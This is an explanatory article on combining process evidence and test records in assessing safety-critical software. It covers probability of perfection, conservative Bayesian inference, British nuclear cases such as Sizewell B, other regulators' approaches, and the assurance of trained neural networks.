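A driverless fleet's mileage is a number, but the evidence about how its developers build and test updates is mostly documents, so assessors usually combine the two by judgement. Since the 1990s, a group of researchers, many of them at City University in London, have looked for a way to combine them by calculation. They use the process evidence to estimate the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, then update their beliefs with the record of tests or service.

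### Failure rates and perfection

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme kinds of assessor. A statistical assessor runs the software under realistic conditions, counts the failures and infers a failure rate. A perfectionist assessor looks for convincing signs that the software has no faults, such as careful reviews, systematic tests and proofs. For a safety assessor, software is "perfect" if it will never cause a safety failure in its stated use. A program can meet this definition despite a spelling mistake on its display, but not if it faithfully carries out a dangerous requirement.

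Most safety standards make more sense from the perfectionist's point of view. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, which they admit is limited, people who build or approve life-critical software think of an extra verification step as raising the chance that the software is free of dangerous faults, rather than as lowering a limit on its failure rate. Rushby says this idea, which Littlewood also proposed, explains why more evidence of correctness should justify a claim of fewer failures. Although correctness has no degrees, an assessor can believe in it more or less strongly. The probability of perfection, written θ below, is that degree of belief.

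Perfect software survives any number of demands, and imperfect software may survive them by luck. The chance of getting through *T* demands is therefore

P(no failure in *T* demands) = θ + (1 − θ) × P(no failure in *T* demands | imperfect).

This probability never falls below θ, however large *T* becomes, whereas at a fixed failure rate the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as demands accumulate. Bertolino and Strigini give examples of how much this difference matters.

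| System | Uses in its lifetime | Probability of failure per use | Chance of no failure in its lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of one nuclear plant | 60 demands | 10⁻³ | 94% |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million flights | 10⁻⁷ | 70% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion trips | 10⁻⁹ | 5% |

Testers can demonstrate the figure in the first row. To give the airliners a 90% chance, they would have to demonstrate about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. That would take roughly 100 million failure-free flights, nearly 30 times as many as the fleet will ever make. A 90% probability of perfection would give all three systems at least a 90% chance.

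A claim of perfection also applies to new uses more readily than a failure rate does. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that it still holds in any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses, even if some demands become more frequent. The reactor software that mishandles two sensors crossing together is imperfect at both plants, although its pfd differs between them.

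Even so, the case cannot rest on θ alone, because θ doesn't measure how badly the software would behave if it had a fault. The Space Shuttle's software, as first delivered, had a fault with a more than 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up, and the fault in Ariane 5's guidance software was certain to cause the loss of the rocket. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault. Bertolino and Strigini therefore want even a perfectionist to test the software, including one who cannot run enough tests to demonstrate the required failure rate.

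### Multiplying two doubts

For a single demand, the same reasoning gives

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect).

An assessor who has only an upper limit for each factor can multiply the limits to get an upper limit for the probability of failure. Rushby uses this bound to compare the nuclear and aviation industries. Nuclear assessors in effect set P(imperfect) to 1, because they assume that the software has faults and rely on tests to limit how often it fails. Aviation assessors set P(failure | imperfect) to 1, because they give no credit for faulty software that rarely fails and rely on the objectives of DO-178C to keep faults out.

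Both assumptions are cautious, but each discards half of the evidence. If aviation regulators took theirs literally, level A work would have to leave less than one chance in a billion of a dangerous fault. Rushby guesses that it leaves about one chance in 10,000. Software of that quality would still meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour if a faulty program failed no more than once in 10⁵ hours. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours instead of three billion.

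The guess is hard to check because it implies that one in 10,000 programs built to level A is dangerous. It may also be too optimistic, because a perfect program must also have correct requirements, and nearly all failures of flight software begin in the requirements.

The same multiplication helps with a protection system that has two separate channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Assessors cannot simply multiply the channels' pfds, because a demand that defeats one program may well defeat the other. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, summarise a way round this that Littlewood and Rushby found. Suppose that channel A is an ordinary complex program, and that channel B is so simple that it may be perfect. Then

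pfd of the system ≤ pfd of A × P(B is imperfect).

Whether B is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives, so A's pfd can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. The resulting bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

In practice the assessor is unsure of both numbers. Littlewood and Povyakalo showed that, at worst, the doubts about them add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each number can therefore be at least 90% sure of their product, however the two doubts are related.

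Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found problems with two ways of learning from the operation of such a system. Some earlier calculations recorded only whether the whole system worked. This ignores occasions when one channel failed and the other kept the plant safe, and it can produce a more optimistic prediction than a model that tracks both channels, even when nothing has failed. But if assessors track both channels, failures of channel A can lead them to conclude that the system is certainly perfect. This happens because the worst-case assumption is that an imperfect channel B always fails when A does, so a single occasion on which A fails and B works would prove that B is perfect. Popov confirms that the assumptions stay conservative when there are no failures, but not otherwise.

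### Assuming the worst about everything else

To combine θ with a test record, an assessor needs some view of how often the software would fail if it were imperfect. Bayesian calculations normally start from a complete prior distribution, which gives how plausible the assessor finds each possible pfd before the test. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true pfd, whereas weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they make predictions every day and soon learn the results.

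If an assessor treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for imperfect software, software that passes its tests soon appears almost certain to be perfect, because most of those pfds are so high that a handful of tests would expose them. This happens even though the assumption looks pessimistic, since it gives imperfect software an average pfd of one half. Starting from θ = 0.5, the assessor would conclude after 1,000 failure-free demands that the software has a 99.95% chance of surviving another 1,000.

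Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this problem. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. In the simplest version, she states only θ.

Suppose that the software has survived *n* demands, and that she wants to know its chance of surviving *n* more. If it is imperfect, with pfd *q*, its chance of surviving the first *n* is *u* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and its chance of surviving all 2*n* is *u*². By Bayes' rule,

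P(no failure in the next *n* | none in the first *n*) = (θ + (1 − θ)*u*²) / (θ + (1 − θ)*u*).

She does not know *u*, so she looks for the value that makes this fraction smallest. If *u* is close to 0, imperfect software would almost certainly have failed already, and its survival points to perfection. If *u* is close to 1, even imperfect software will probably survive again. The worst case is in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

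(1 − θ)*u*² + 2θ*u* − θ = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is *u* = √θ / (1 + √θ). At that point the fraction equals 2*u*, so

P(no failure in the next *n* | none in the first *n*) ≥ 2√θ / (1 + √θ).

She may consider several pfds possible for imperfect software, not just one. This cannot make the result worse, because the average of *u*² is at least the square of the average of *u*.

| Prior probability of perfection, θ | Guaranteed chance of surviving as many demands again |
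|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 99.7% |

The formula covers the special case in which the future period is exactly as long as the past one. Strigini and Povyakalo do not state it, but it follows from their general result and agrees with the figures they report. In their example, a fleet of cars runs a safety-critical system for a year without a failure. They put the worst-case chance of another year without failure above 80% for θ = 0.5 and above 95% for θ = 0.9.

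For θ = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000, the worst case is software that fails about once in 1,100 demands, because it could plausibly pass the test (a 41% chance) and still fail during the next 1,000 demands (a 59% chance). For the observer who began in near ignorance, there was an even chance of a second failure-free run as long as the first. Under CBI, the chance is at least even once θ reaches one in nine.

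The guarantee is stronger when future operation is shorter than the test. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that will face 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 in testing. With θ = 0.9, their general formula gives it at least a 99.6% chance of never failing. As future operation grows longer than the test, the guarantee falls towards θ, so a fleet that will make billions of trips gains little from a short trial.

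The worst-case prior depends on the question being asked. With θ = 0.5 and the prior in the example above, the test would raise the probability of perfection from 50% to 71%, but the assessor cannot report 71% as a cautious figure. If imperfect software failed only once in a billion demands, 1,000 successes would be almost no evidence that the software was perfect. For a cautious figure, she would have to search again for the worst case, this time for the probability of perfection.

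A single genuine failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software is imperfect. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as a strength. When software reputed to be perfect fails, engineers normally take it out of service and repair it, which creates a new product that needs a new prior. Otherwise they have to show that the design did not cause the failure, or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to tolerate.

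The derivation also assumes that the demands are independent. Suppose a program fails on every demand during one week in 100, because of a condition that lasts all week, and works the rest of the time. Its pfd is 1%, yet it has a 90% chance of passing a ten-week test, even if the test contains 10,000 demands. If its failures were independent, it would have practically no chance of passing. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2023), Salako and Zhao show how to include doubt about independence in CBI, and warn that ignoring it can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Researchers have also adapted CBI to road tests of driverless cars and to systems that contain neural networks, where the prior again has to come from what engineers know before the test.

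### Where the prior comes from

Process evidence enters the calculation through θ, so the result is only as reliable as the inference from that evidence to θ. Bertolino and Strigini think a θ above 90% is plausible in two situations. One is when the program is extremely simple and thoroughly checked, such as a few lines that compare a sensor reading with a limit. The other is when the claim concerns only a particular kind of failure, such as the program locking up, and a proof has ruled that failure out. They think large telephone exchanges and word processors have a negligible chance of being perfect.

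One way to estimate θ is to count faults on their way in and out. In *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments* (2002), Bloomfield and Guerra treat development as a series of phases, each of which introduces some faults and removes others. Suppose that designers introduce 20 faults on average and reviews remove 90% of them, leaving 2. Programmers then add 30, and testing and analysis remove 99% of the 32. The finished program has 0.32 faults on average. If faults survive independently of one another, the number left follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none is left is

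e^(−0.32) ≈ 73%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive θ is to the removal rates. If testing and analysis remove 97% of the faults instead of 99%, the average rises to 0.96 and θ falls to 38%. Few companies know their removal rates to within two percentage points. Independence is also doubtful, because a misread requirement that gets past the reviewers may also mislead the testers.

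Another source is the company's track record. Developers often argue that their new system deserves trust because similar ones have worked well, and Zhao and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. They treat a development process as drawing programs from a pool of possible ones, and θ as the share of the pool that is perfect. Each earlier product is one draw. Nobody can observe whether an earlier product was perfect, only that it has not failed so far.

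In the simplest model, every imperfect program has a pfd of 10⁻³. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time, and a 10% doubt that it does so at least 99% of the time. The table shows how the 5% doubt changes in the worst case.

| Earlier products without a failure | Demands on each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
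| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Increasing the number of demands a hundredfold makes no visible difference, because 10,000 demands are already enough to expose a program with a pfd of 10⁻³. Adding more products helps a great deal, because each one provides new evidence about the process.

Zhao and colleagues call the fixed pfd unrealistic. Without it, the assessor also has to say how often the process produces programs that are imperfect but reliable enough to pass all the tests. When they let the assessor state only one limited belief about this share and one about θ, a perfect record from ten products raised the doubt from 5% to as much as 5.7%. This can happen because a good record rules out processes that produce unreliable programs. In the worst case, the best remaining explanation is a process that produces many reliable programs with a rare fault in each, and so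 slightly fewer perfect ones than the developer claims.

The assessor can solve this problem by stating a second belief about θ and a firm upper limit on the share of imperfect programs that pass. In one favourable example with 50 products, the doubt then falls from 5% to 0.05%. But the upper limit is hard to justify, and the result depends heavily on it. In an imaginary negotiation, a nuclear operator and its regulator consider the same 50 products. The operator ends with a doubt of 0.05% and the regulator with one of 11%, slightly more than the regulator started with, mainly because the regulator allows a much higher limit.

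Most companies also have fewer than fifty similar products, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is most convincing when the same team used the same methods on the same kind of problem, under similar budgets and deadlines. An assessor could find more examples by including every product built to a given standard, but would then credit a below-average company with the industry's record.

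Strigini and Povyakalo address the related problem that earlier products may not have been perfect. A product that has run for a long time without trouble probably has a pfd that is either zero or very small. They therefore replace the belief in perfection with a belief that the pfd is no higher than some tiny value, and carry out the same worst-case search. For a reactor with 60 demands over its lifetime, software that fails once in a billion demands is practically equivalent to perfect software.

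### When new software replaces old

When a new system replaces an old one, the old one is an especially relevant earlier product for the assessor to consider. For example, a nuclear plant may replace its protection system with a better one that does the same job. Regulators already rely on such comparisons. One US approval route for medical devices requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before.

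*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that it can be optimistic to take an assessor's beliefs about an old system as the prior for its replacement and then update them with tests. This is true even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old, which would seem to make the method cautious.

As a simplified example, suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.1. The developers improve it, so that the new system is either perfect or has a pfd of 0.01. The new system then handles 100 demands without failing.

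| | Prior borrowed from the old system | Correct prior for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Pfd if imperfect | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that imperfect software passes 100 demands | 0.003% | 37% |
| Expected pfd after the test | 0.000003 | 0.003 |

The borrowed prior gives an expected pfd about 1,000 times too low. After the improvement, software that would have failed the test can easily pass it while still having faults, so a pass is much weaker evidence than it would have been for the old system.

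The error is smaller when the old system's possible pfds are spread smoothly over a range. In one case that Littlewood and colleagues work out, these pfds average about 10⁻³. After the new system passes 100,000 demands, its expected pfd could be as high as 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the borrowed prior gives about 9 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a third of that.

Doubt about the improvement weakens the result more. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, then in a similar case no amount of testing can bring the worst-case pfd below about 10⁻⁴, because the remaining 10% might be exactly the cases in which the old system was at its best. Believing that the old system may be perfect removes this limit. If the assessor also gives it an even chance of being perfect, the worst-case pfd after 100,000 demands falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

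An assessor who carries a driverless fleet's record over to its next software release is in the same position. The developers' tests on the update may justify 90% confidence that it is no worse than the previous release. The assessor then needs enough miles, driven before and after the update, to offset the remaining 10% doubt.

### How far to trust the result

CBI is conservative only about what the assessor leaves out, so it does not protect against a mistake in what she states. If she sets θ to 0.9 when the evidence justifies only 0.5, she will report a worst-case chance of a failure in the next *n* demands of 3% instead of 17%. There is little reason to expect assessors to agree on θ, given that the 12 experts' estimates for one system ranged over several orders of magnitude. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available.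 They expect the approach to be most useful, for now, to companies that keep good internal records and to regulators who want to see how far a developer's claim depends on an optimistic prior.

A calculation can also be too conservative to be useful. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) asked how far failure-free tests alone can raise θ. Their assessor initially gives a 50% probability that the software is perfect and a 1% probability that its pfd is worse than 10⁻³. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the guaranteed probability of perfection is only 50.5%. Even infinitely many demands would not raise it further, because in the worst case the software is imperfect but fails too rarely for any test to reveal it.

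They then excluded priors that they thought no reasonable assessor would hold, such as one that gives a 20% chance to a pfd of exactly 0.1234. They also required the plausible pfds to follow a smooth, single-peaked curve from a standard family. With these restrictions, the same 100,000 demands raise θ to 96%. The whole difference from the earlier result comes from assumptions about the shape of the curve. Zhao and colleagues insist that the assessor make such exclusions before seeing the results, because otherwise she could keep discarding priors until she liked the answer.

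The two kinds of evidence may also be wrong for the same reason. Engineers call a case that supports one claim with separate bodies of evidence a multi-legged argument, and British nuclear regulators ask for one. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright studied a simple version with one leg based on statistical testing and one on verification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third of what it had been. But they also found cases in which an entirely favourable second leg left the assessor less confident than before. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

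A long run of good results can mean that the software is good, or that the people checking it have all missed the same problem. If an assessor already suspects that the specification is wrong, a proof and a test that both agree with it may strengthen her suspicion that both depend on the same mistake.

Shared flaws affect CBI too. Suppose that θ is 0.9, but there is also a 5% chance that the requirements contain a dangerous mistake that the reviewers missed and the test oracle copies. If the mistake exists, the software will pass every test but may fail as soon as it meets the real condition. The guaranteed chance of surviving as many further demands as it passed in testing drops from 97% to about 92%, and more testing with the same oracle cannot reduce the 5% doubt.

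## How do regulators use the two together?

Regulators rarely ask for calculations like these. They decide in advance what evidence an applicant must supply, and whether strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of the other. These decisions differ between industries and countries, and some regulators have changed theirs.

### Two legs in British nuclear safety

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Britain. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), describes a safety case with two parts, or legs. The first leg, production excellence, demonstrates that the supplier did good work at every stage, from the specification to the commissioned system. The supplier has to follow accepted design standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. The second leg, independent confidence building, is a thorough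 examination of the finished system by people outside the supplier's organisation.

Each of the two legs contains both process evidence and product evidence. Production excellence includes a comprehensive test programme, and the independent team checks the design process as well as the code. The legs differ in who does the work and when. The independent team normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own verification, so any faults it finds are ones the supplier's process missed.

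The independent checks also test the production process. If they reveal many faults, the licensee has to correct them and also re-examine the production process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere. It then has to repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

ONR accepts that strengthening one leg might reduce what inspectors expect of the other, "but both legs need to be sound". If the supplier's process has a weakness, such as missing review records, the licensee must compensate with work aimed at that weakness, for example by analysing the code with a static analysis tool. It cannot then count the same analysis as independent confidence building, although a second analysis with another tool may be different enough to count.

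The guide also limits the probability of failure on demand (pfd) that a licensee can claim. Without a robust justification, the licensee can claim a pfd of no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system. A robust justification allows a claim as low as 10⁻⁴ for a single system. Where several different systems protect against the most serious accidents and one of them uses a computer, at least one of the others should not.

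### What happened at Sizewell B

The primary protection system at Sizewell B was a hard test of this approach. In 1991 ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, judged that the lowest pfd anyone could claim for such software was 10⁻⁴. Even that claim depended on meeting demanding conditions for standards, quality assurance, traceable requirements, commissioning tests and an independent assessment of the final product. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament that the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation without an acceptable safety case.

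Wilkie (1993), in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*, reported that the British Computer Society thought it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The society suggested upgrading the hard-wired backup. Nuclear Electric, which was building the station, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

After the developers had written the code, analysts examined it with MALPAS, a static analysis tool. Ward's *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (1993) describes this analysis. Two Nuclear Electric engineers also presented a paper on demonstrating that the program stored in memory chips was equivalent to the source code. Such a comparison can catch compiler errors that source code analysis would miss.

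Accounts of the statistical testing differ. Littlewood described a test large enough to support 10⁻⁴. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that engineers tested the final version with 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. These may have been separate tests. The 5,000-demand test would be enough to support the accepted figure of 10⁻³, but not 10⁻⁴.

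*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reported the findings of a study group that advised the government on nuclear safety. The purchaser's independent assessment took about as much effort as the development itself, whereas some defence projects tried to limit such work to a few per cent of the development budget. The group called recent British experience "very expensive" for each safety function, given the "rather modest integrity" the regulator had accepted.

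The group still wanted safety cases to have several legs, and asked for research into which combinations gave the most safety for the money. It also concluded that conforming to the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for purpose.

### Testing the parts of a larger system

Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in Somerset, is following the same approach. Atkins, the company evaluating its protection software, said the work would be the biggest formal proof completed with MALPAS (Atkins, 2020). Testing also plays a significant part in the safety justification, according to ONR (2024). When inspectors visited in March 2024, engineers in Germany were testing one version of the system, but a later version was to be delivered to the site. The results will count towards the delivered version only if the engineers can show that the changes between the two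 did not affect what they tested.

At both stations, engineers had the hardware to run statistical tests on only one component, not the whole system. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what engineers can conclude from such tests without assuming that components fail independently. Suppose a system fails only when components A and B both fail. In the worst case, they always fail on the same demands. Any demand that makes the system fail would then make either component fail when tested alone, so the two sets of tests can be added together. About 2,300 failure-free demands on each component would support a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, as would 4,600 on the whole system.

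If either component can defeat the system alone, the result depends on whichever has had fewer tests. In general, for a confidence level of 1 − α,

pfd ≤ ln(1/α) / *N*,

where *N* is the smallest total number of tests on any group of components whose joint failure would defeat the system. The formula covers only software faults, so engineers have to assess hardware wear separately.

### When the stakes are lower

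Nuclear plants also contain many ordinary commercial devices that contain software, such as digital pressure sensors. Slides by Kuball (2024) of EDF Energy show how the company applies the two legs to these devices. For production excellence, assessors examine the manufacturer's processes with a method called Emphasis, which is based on IEC 61508. For independent confidence building, they choose from a list that includes commissioning tests, prior use, static analysis, certification and the supplier's pedigree. Certification and pedigree can consist largely of process evidence.

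A less demanding reliability claim requires fewer tests. Engineers ran 395 statistical tests without a failure on replacement software at the Dungeness B station, enough to support a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻² with 98% confidence.

Guerra and Sheridan (2014) argue in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* that good process evidence is not enough, even for a system that only has to work nine times in ten. They worked at Adelard, which justifies such systems for nuclear operators. They recommend using both compliance with a standard and direct claims about behaviour, even within the production excellence leg.

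One example is an instrument that has been on sale for many years. Its manufacturer followed the good practice of 20 years ago, but has since lost some documents, and the engineers have left. Assessors can make up for the missing evidence of how it was developed with claims about the instrument's response time or its tolerance of abnormal inputs, supported by static analysis, black-box tests and field records.

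A second instrument may have a similar gap in its file because its manufacturer never worked in an orderly way. If the manufacturer did not track versions, nobody can be sure that the tests and field records belong to the version on sale, and more of the same evidence will not help. Assessors therefore need to know why documents are missing before they accept a substitute. Guerra and Sheridan conclude that even a case based on behaviour requires an understanding of the development process and confidence in version control.

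Assessors may have neither process nor product evidence for an ordinary PC running Windows. For modest claims (SIL 1 or below), they can instead work out how the PC might fail and what harm would follow. They can then change the surrounding system or procedures to prevent that harm, though this doesn't make the PC itself more reliable.

Guerra and Sheridan sell this kind of work, and their examples are modified composites of real assessments. They make a good case that combining the two approaches exposes problems that either would miss alone, but they do not compare the results with those of a cheaper method.

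### Air traffic control and defence

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority gives process evidence a narrower role. In 1998 it drafted SW01, a set of rules for software in air traffic systems. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) describes SW01 as goal-based. Goal-based rules state what an organisation must show and let it choose the methods.

Under SW01, the organisation has to argue that its safety requirements are valid and traceable through the design, and that the software satisfies them. It also has to show that other software does not interfere with the safety functions, and that all the evidence comes from a known version. Direct evidence for these claims comes from tests, analysis or service experience. Backing evidence, such as a tester's training record, can strengthen a test result but cannot replace it.

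The Ministry of Defence began with prescribed methods. After finding defects in some operational systems, it published a draft of Defence Standard 00-55 in 1989, based on mathematical verification and statistical testing. Bloomfield and Bishop say that people tried to avoid these requirements by classifying systems as not safety-critical. This was one reason for a companion standard, 00-56, which covered the whole system, not just its software.

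In 1997 the full version of 00-55 became the first standard to require a software safety case explicitly. It still called for proof and statistical testing, but gave contractors some flexibility in how they justified the software. It also usually ranked direct evidence above indirect, and quantitative evidence above qualitative. In 2004 the ministry merged it into 00-56 and dropped the software integrity levels.

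The ministry partly reversed this change in the mid-2010s, when it revived 00-55 as a separate standard for programmable equipment. The revived standard lets contractors use recognised civil standards, such as DO-178C, to support their safety arguments. Without prescribed methods, each contractor and project team must negotiate what counts as enough evidence. An established standard gives them a starting point, though meeting it does not show that a particular weapon or aircraft is safe.

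### SIL certificates in American nuclear plants

American nuclear operators must use a procedure called commercial-grade dedication to show that a commercial device is suitable for a safety function. The operator identifies the characteristics that matter for safety and verifies each one. Inspections and tests can verify a device's size, accuracy and response time. For digital equipment, the operator must also consider dependability, which includes how well the manufacturer designed the software. Operators have usually done this by examining the manufacturer's development process.

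Nack (2016), in *Standardizing Functional Safety Assessments for Off-the-Shelf Instrumentation and Controls*, argued that a certificate from a trusted third party could replace much of a buyer's own evaluation of a commercial device. Buyers often know little about how such a device was developed, and evaluating it can cost far more than the device. Nack proposed that certification to SIL 2 or higher would justify some assumptions about the manufacturer's design process, and supported this with published documents for two certified products, a transmitter and a valve controller. These documents can show that the manufacturers worked carefully, but not that certified devices fail less often. Nack worked for a nuclear supplier and acknowledged a bias towards that industry.

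Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guidance document NEI 17-06, a buyer can use a safety integrity level (SIL) certificate from an accredited certifier as evidence that a device is dependable. The guidance relies partly on field data from the Electric Power Research Institute for SIL-certified controllers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed the approach, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.250 in 2022. The buyer must still verify the device's other important characteristics and show that it suits its intended use. The certificate thus mainly replaces the buyer's own investigation of the manufacturer, which is also process evidence.

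The saving depends on the certifier, because every buyer who relies on the certificate will miss any weakness the certifier overlooks. In 1998 the British study group said that third-party assessment against standards could reduce both licensing costs and the threat of "inappropriate approvals", but it wanted someone to monitor carefully what the assessment agencies claimed to have approved.

### Three properties instead of a list

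The FAA and NASA have explored an alternative to the long lists of objectives in aviation guidelines. Working with industry, they developed three Overarching Properties that an applicant would have to demonstrate.

| Property | What the applicant has to show | A fault that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the system. | The specification treats a slowly turning spindle as stopped. |
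| Correctness | The system does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions. | The programmer types 165 bar instead of 155. |
| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. | Leftover code from an older product switches off an alarm. |

The objectives of DO-178C mostly concern correctness. Making intent a separate property directs attention to the requirements, where nearly all failures of flight software begin. But the properties do not specify how much evidence is enough. As with the York approach, an applicant who uses them must make an argument, and the regulator needs people who can judge it.

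The FAA already accepts routes to approval other than DO-178C, so an applicant could propose an argument based on the three properties. In practice, the properties have been a subject of research and case studies, and DO-178C has remained the normal route.

### Approving the company

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went furthest towards letting process evidence replace product evidence. Medical software can change every few weeks, while the agency's reviews were designed for devices that change slowly. In 2017 the FDA began a precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The agency would assess a company's culture and its record in areas like product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity. A company that did well could sell lower-risk software with a shorter review, or none, and the agency would monitor how the products performed in use.

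The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA concluded that it could not use the approach under its existing legal powers and that a new scheme would need legislation. American law classifies types of device, not companies. If the agency created a lighter route for one company's new type of device, other companies could use the same route for similar devices without having passed the appraisal. The pilot also relied on volunteer companies and had few suitable products on which to test the idea.

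The end of the pilot is therefore not evidence that good companies make unsafe software, and the pilot did not show that an appraisal can identify which companies make safe software. To find out, the FDA would have had to appraise many companies, also review their products in the normal way, and check whether the results agreed.

### What can replace what

| Arrangement | Role of process evidence | Can it reduce the product evidence required? |
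|---|---|---|
| British nuclear safety systems | Part of both legs | To some extent, but both legs must be sound |
| SW01 | Makes direct evidence credible | No, every claim needs direct evidence |
| American dedication of commercial nuclear equipment | A SIL certificate supports dependability | Not for the device's other characteristics |
| FDA pilot | Appraisal of the company | Yes, for lower-risk software |

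Every arrangement that regulators adopted requires some evidence about the product itself. Good process evidence can reduce how much product evidence they ask for, or spare a buyer from repeating an investigation that someone else has already done. Regulators let process evidence count for more when a failure would do less harm or another system would limit the damage. They could approve Sizewell B's software at 10⁻³, despite the doubts about its length, because the plant had a second protection system that did not use software.

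## Does a good training process give confidence in a trained model?

Sizewell B's assessors could take any line of the protection software and ask what it was for. Nobody can do this with a trained model, whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. The developers choose the data and the training method, and a program then adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the data well enough. Assessors can still examine how the developers trained the model, but they also need to know how much they can infer about the model from a good training process.

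### The missing trace

For critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. These links reveal requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on an aircraft's nose. The network multiplies the pixel values by weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers, using ten million weights in all. One requirement is to find a wet runway at dusk from three kilometres away. Almost every weight affects almost every output, so no separate group of weights meets this requirement, and an engineer cannot say which requirement any one weight serves.

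The program that runs the network is ordinary code, so the company can trace and test it in the usual way. It consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and its most common decision is whether to replace a number with zero because it is negative. A single picture will normally trigger both outcomes of that decision thousands of times, so the company could achieve full MC/DC coverage with a few pictures and learn almost nothing about whether the network can find a runway. Rushby valued coverage partly because it can expose code that does not trace to any requirement, but it would not reveal that the network had learned to treat any long grey strip as a runway.

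The requirements are also less complete than they look. Developers train a network to recognize runways because they cannot specify in pixels what a runway looks like. The training images and their labels therefore act as part of the specification, and a gap in the data has much the same effect as a missing requirement.

### What the developers record instead

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers one replacement for the trace. AMLAS, from the University of York, combines safety case patterns with a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The table applies the same general sequence to the runway detector.

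| Step | What the team records | A mistake this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The conditions in which the detector must work, and the accuracy it needs | Nobody has decided whether it must work in snow. |
| Data requirements | The number of pictures needed for each condition | Nearly all the pictures show dry runways at midday. |
| Data checks | A second person's labels for a sample of pictures | Some labels mark a taxiway as the runway. |
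| Training | Versions of the data and code, the settings, and every model tried | The team tried 20 models and reported only the best. |
| Independent test | Results at airports that do not appear in the training data | The detector has memorised particular airports. |
| Installation | Results on the aircraft's own computer | Rounding the weights to save memory has made the detector less accurate. |

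The data requirements matter because ordinary collection leaves gaps. Suppose the team distinguishes five distances, four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and three runway surfaces. That makes 300 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would make 30,000. If the team instead takes 30,000 pictures on ordinary flights, and 5% of flights arrive at dusk and 2% in snow, only about 30 pictures will show snow at dusk. Those are split among 15 combinations of distance and surface, so each combination gets about two pictures instead of 100.

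Keeping the test data separate also takes care. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 1,200 during a two-minute approach, and neighbouring pictures are almost identical. If the team shuffles all the pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, the detector will be tested on near copies of its training pictures. The team should reserve all the pictures from some airports for testing and count each approach as one test.

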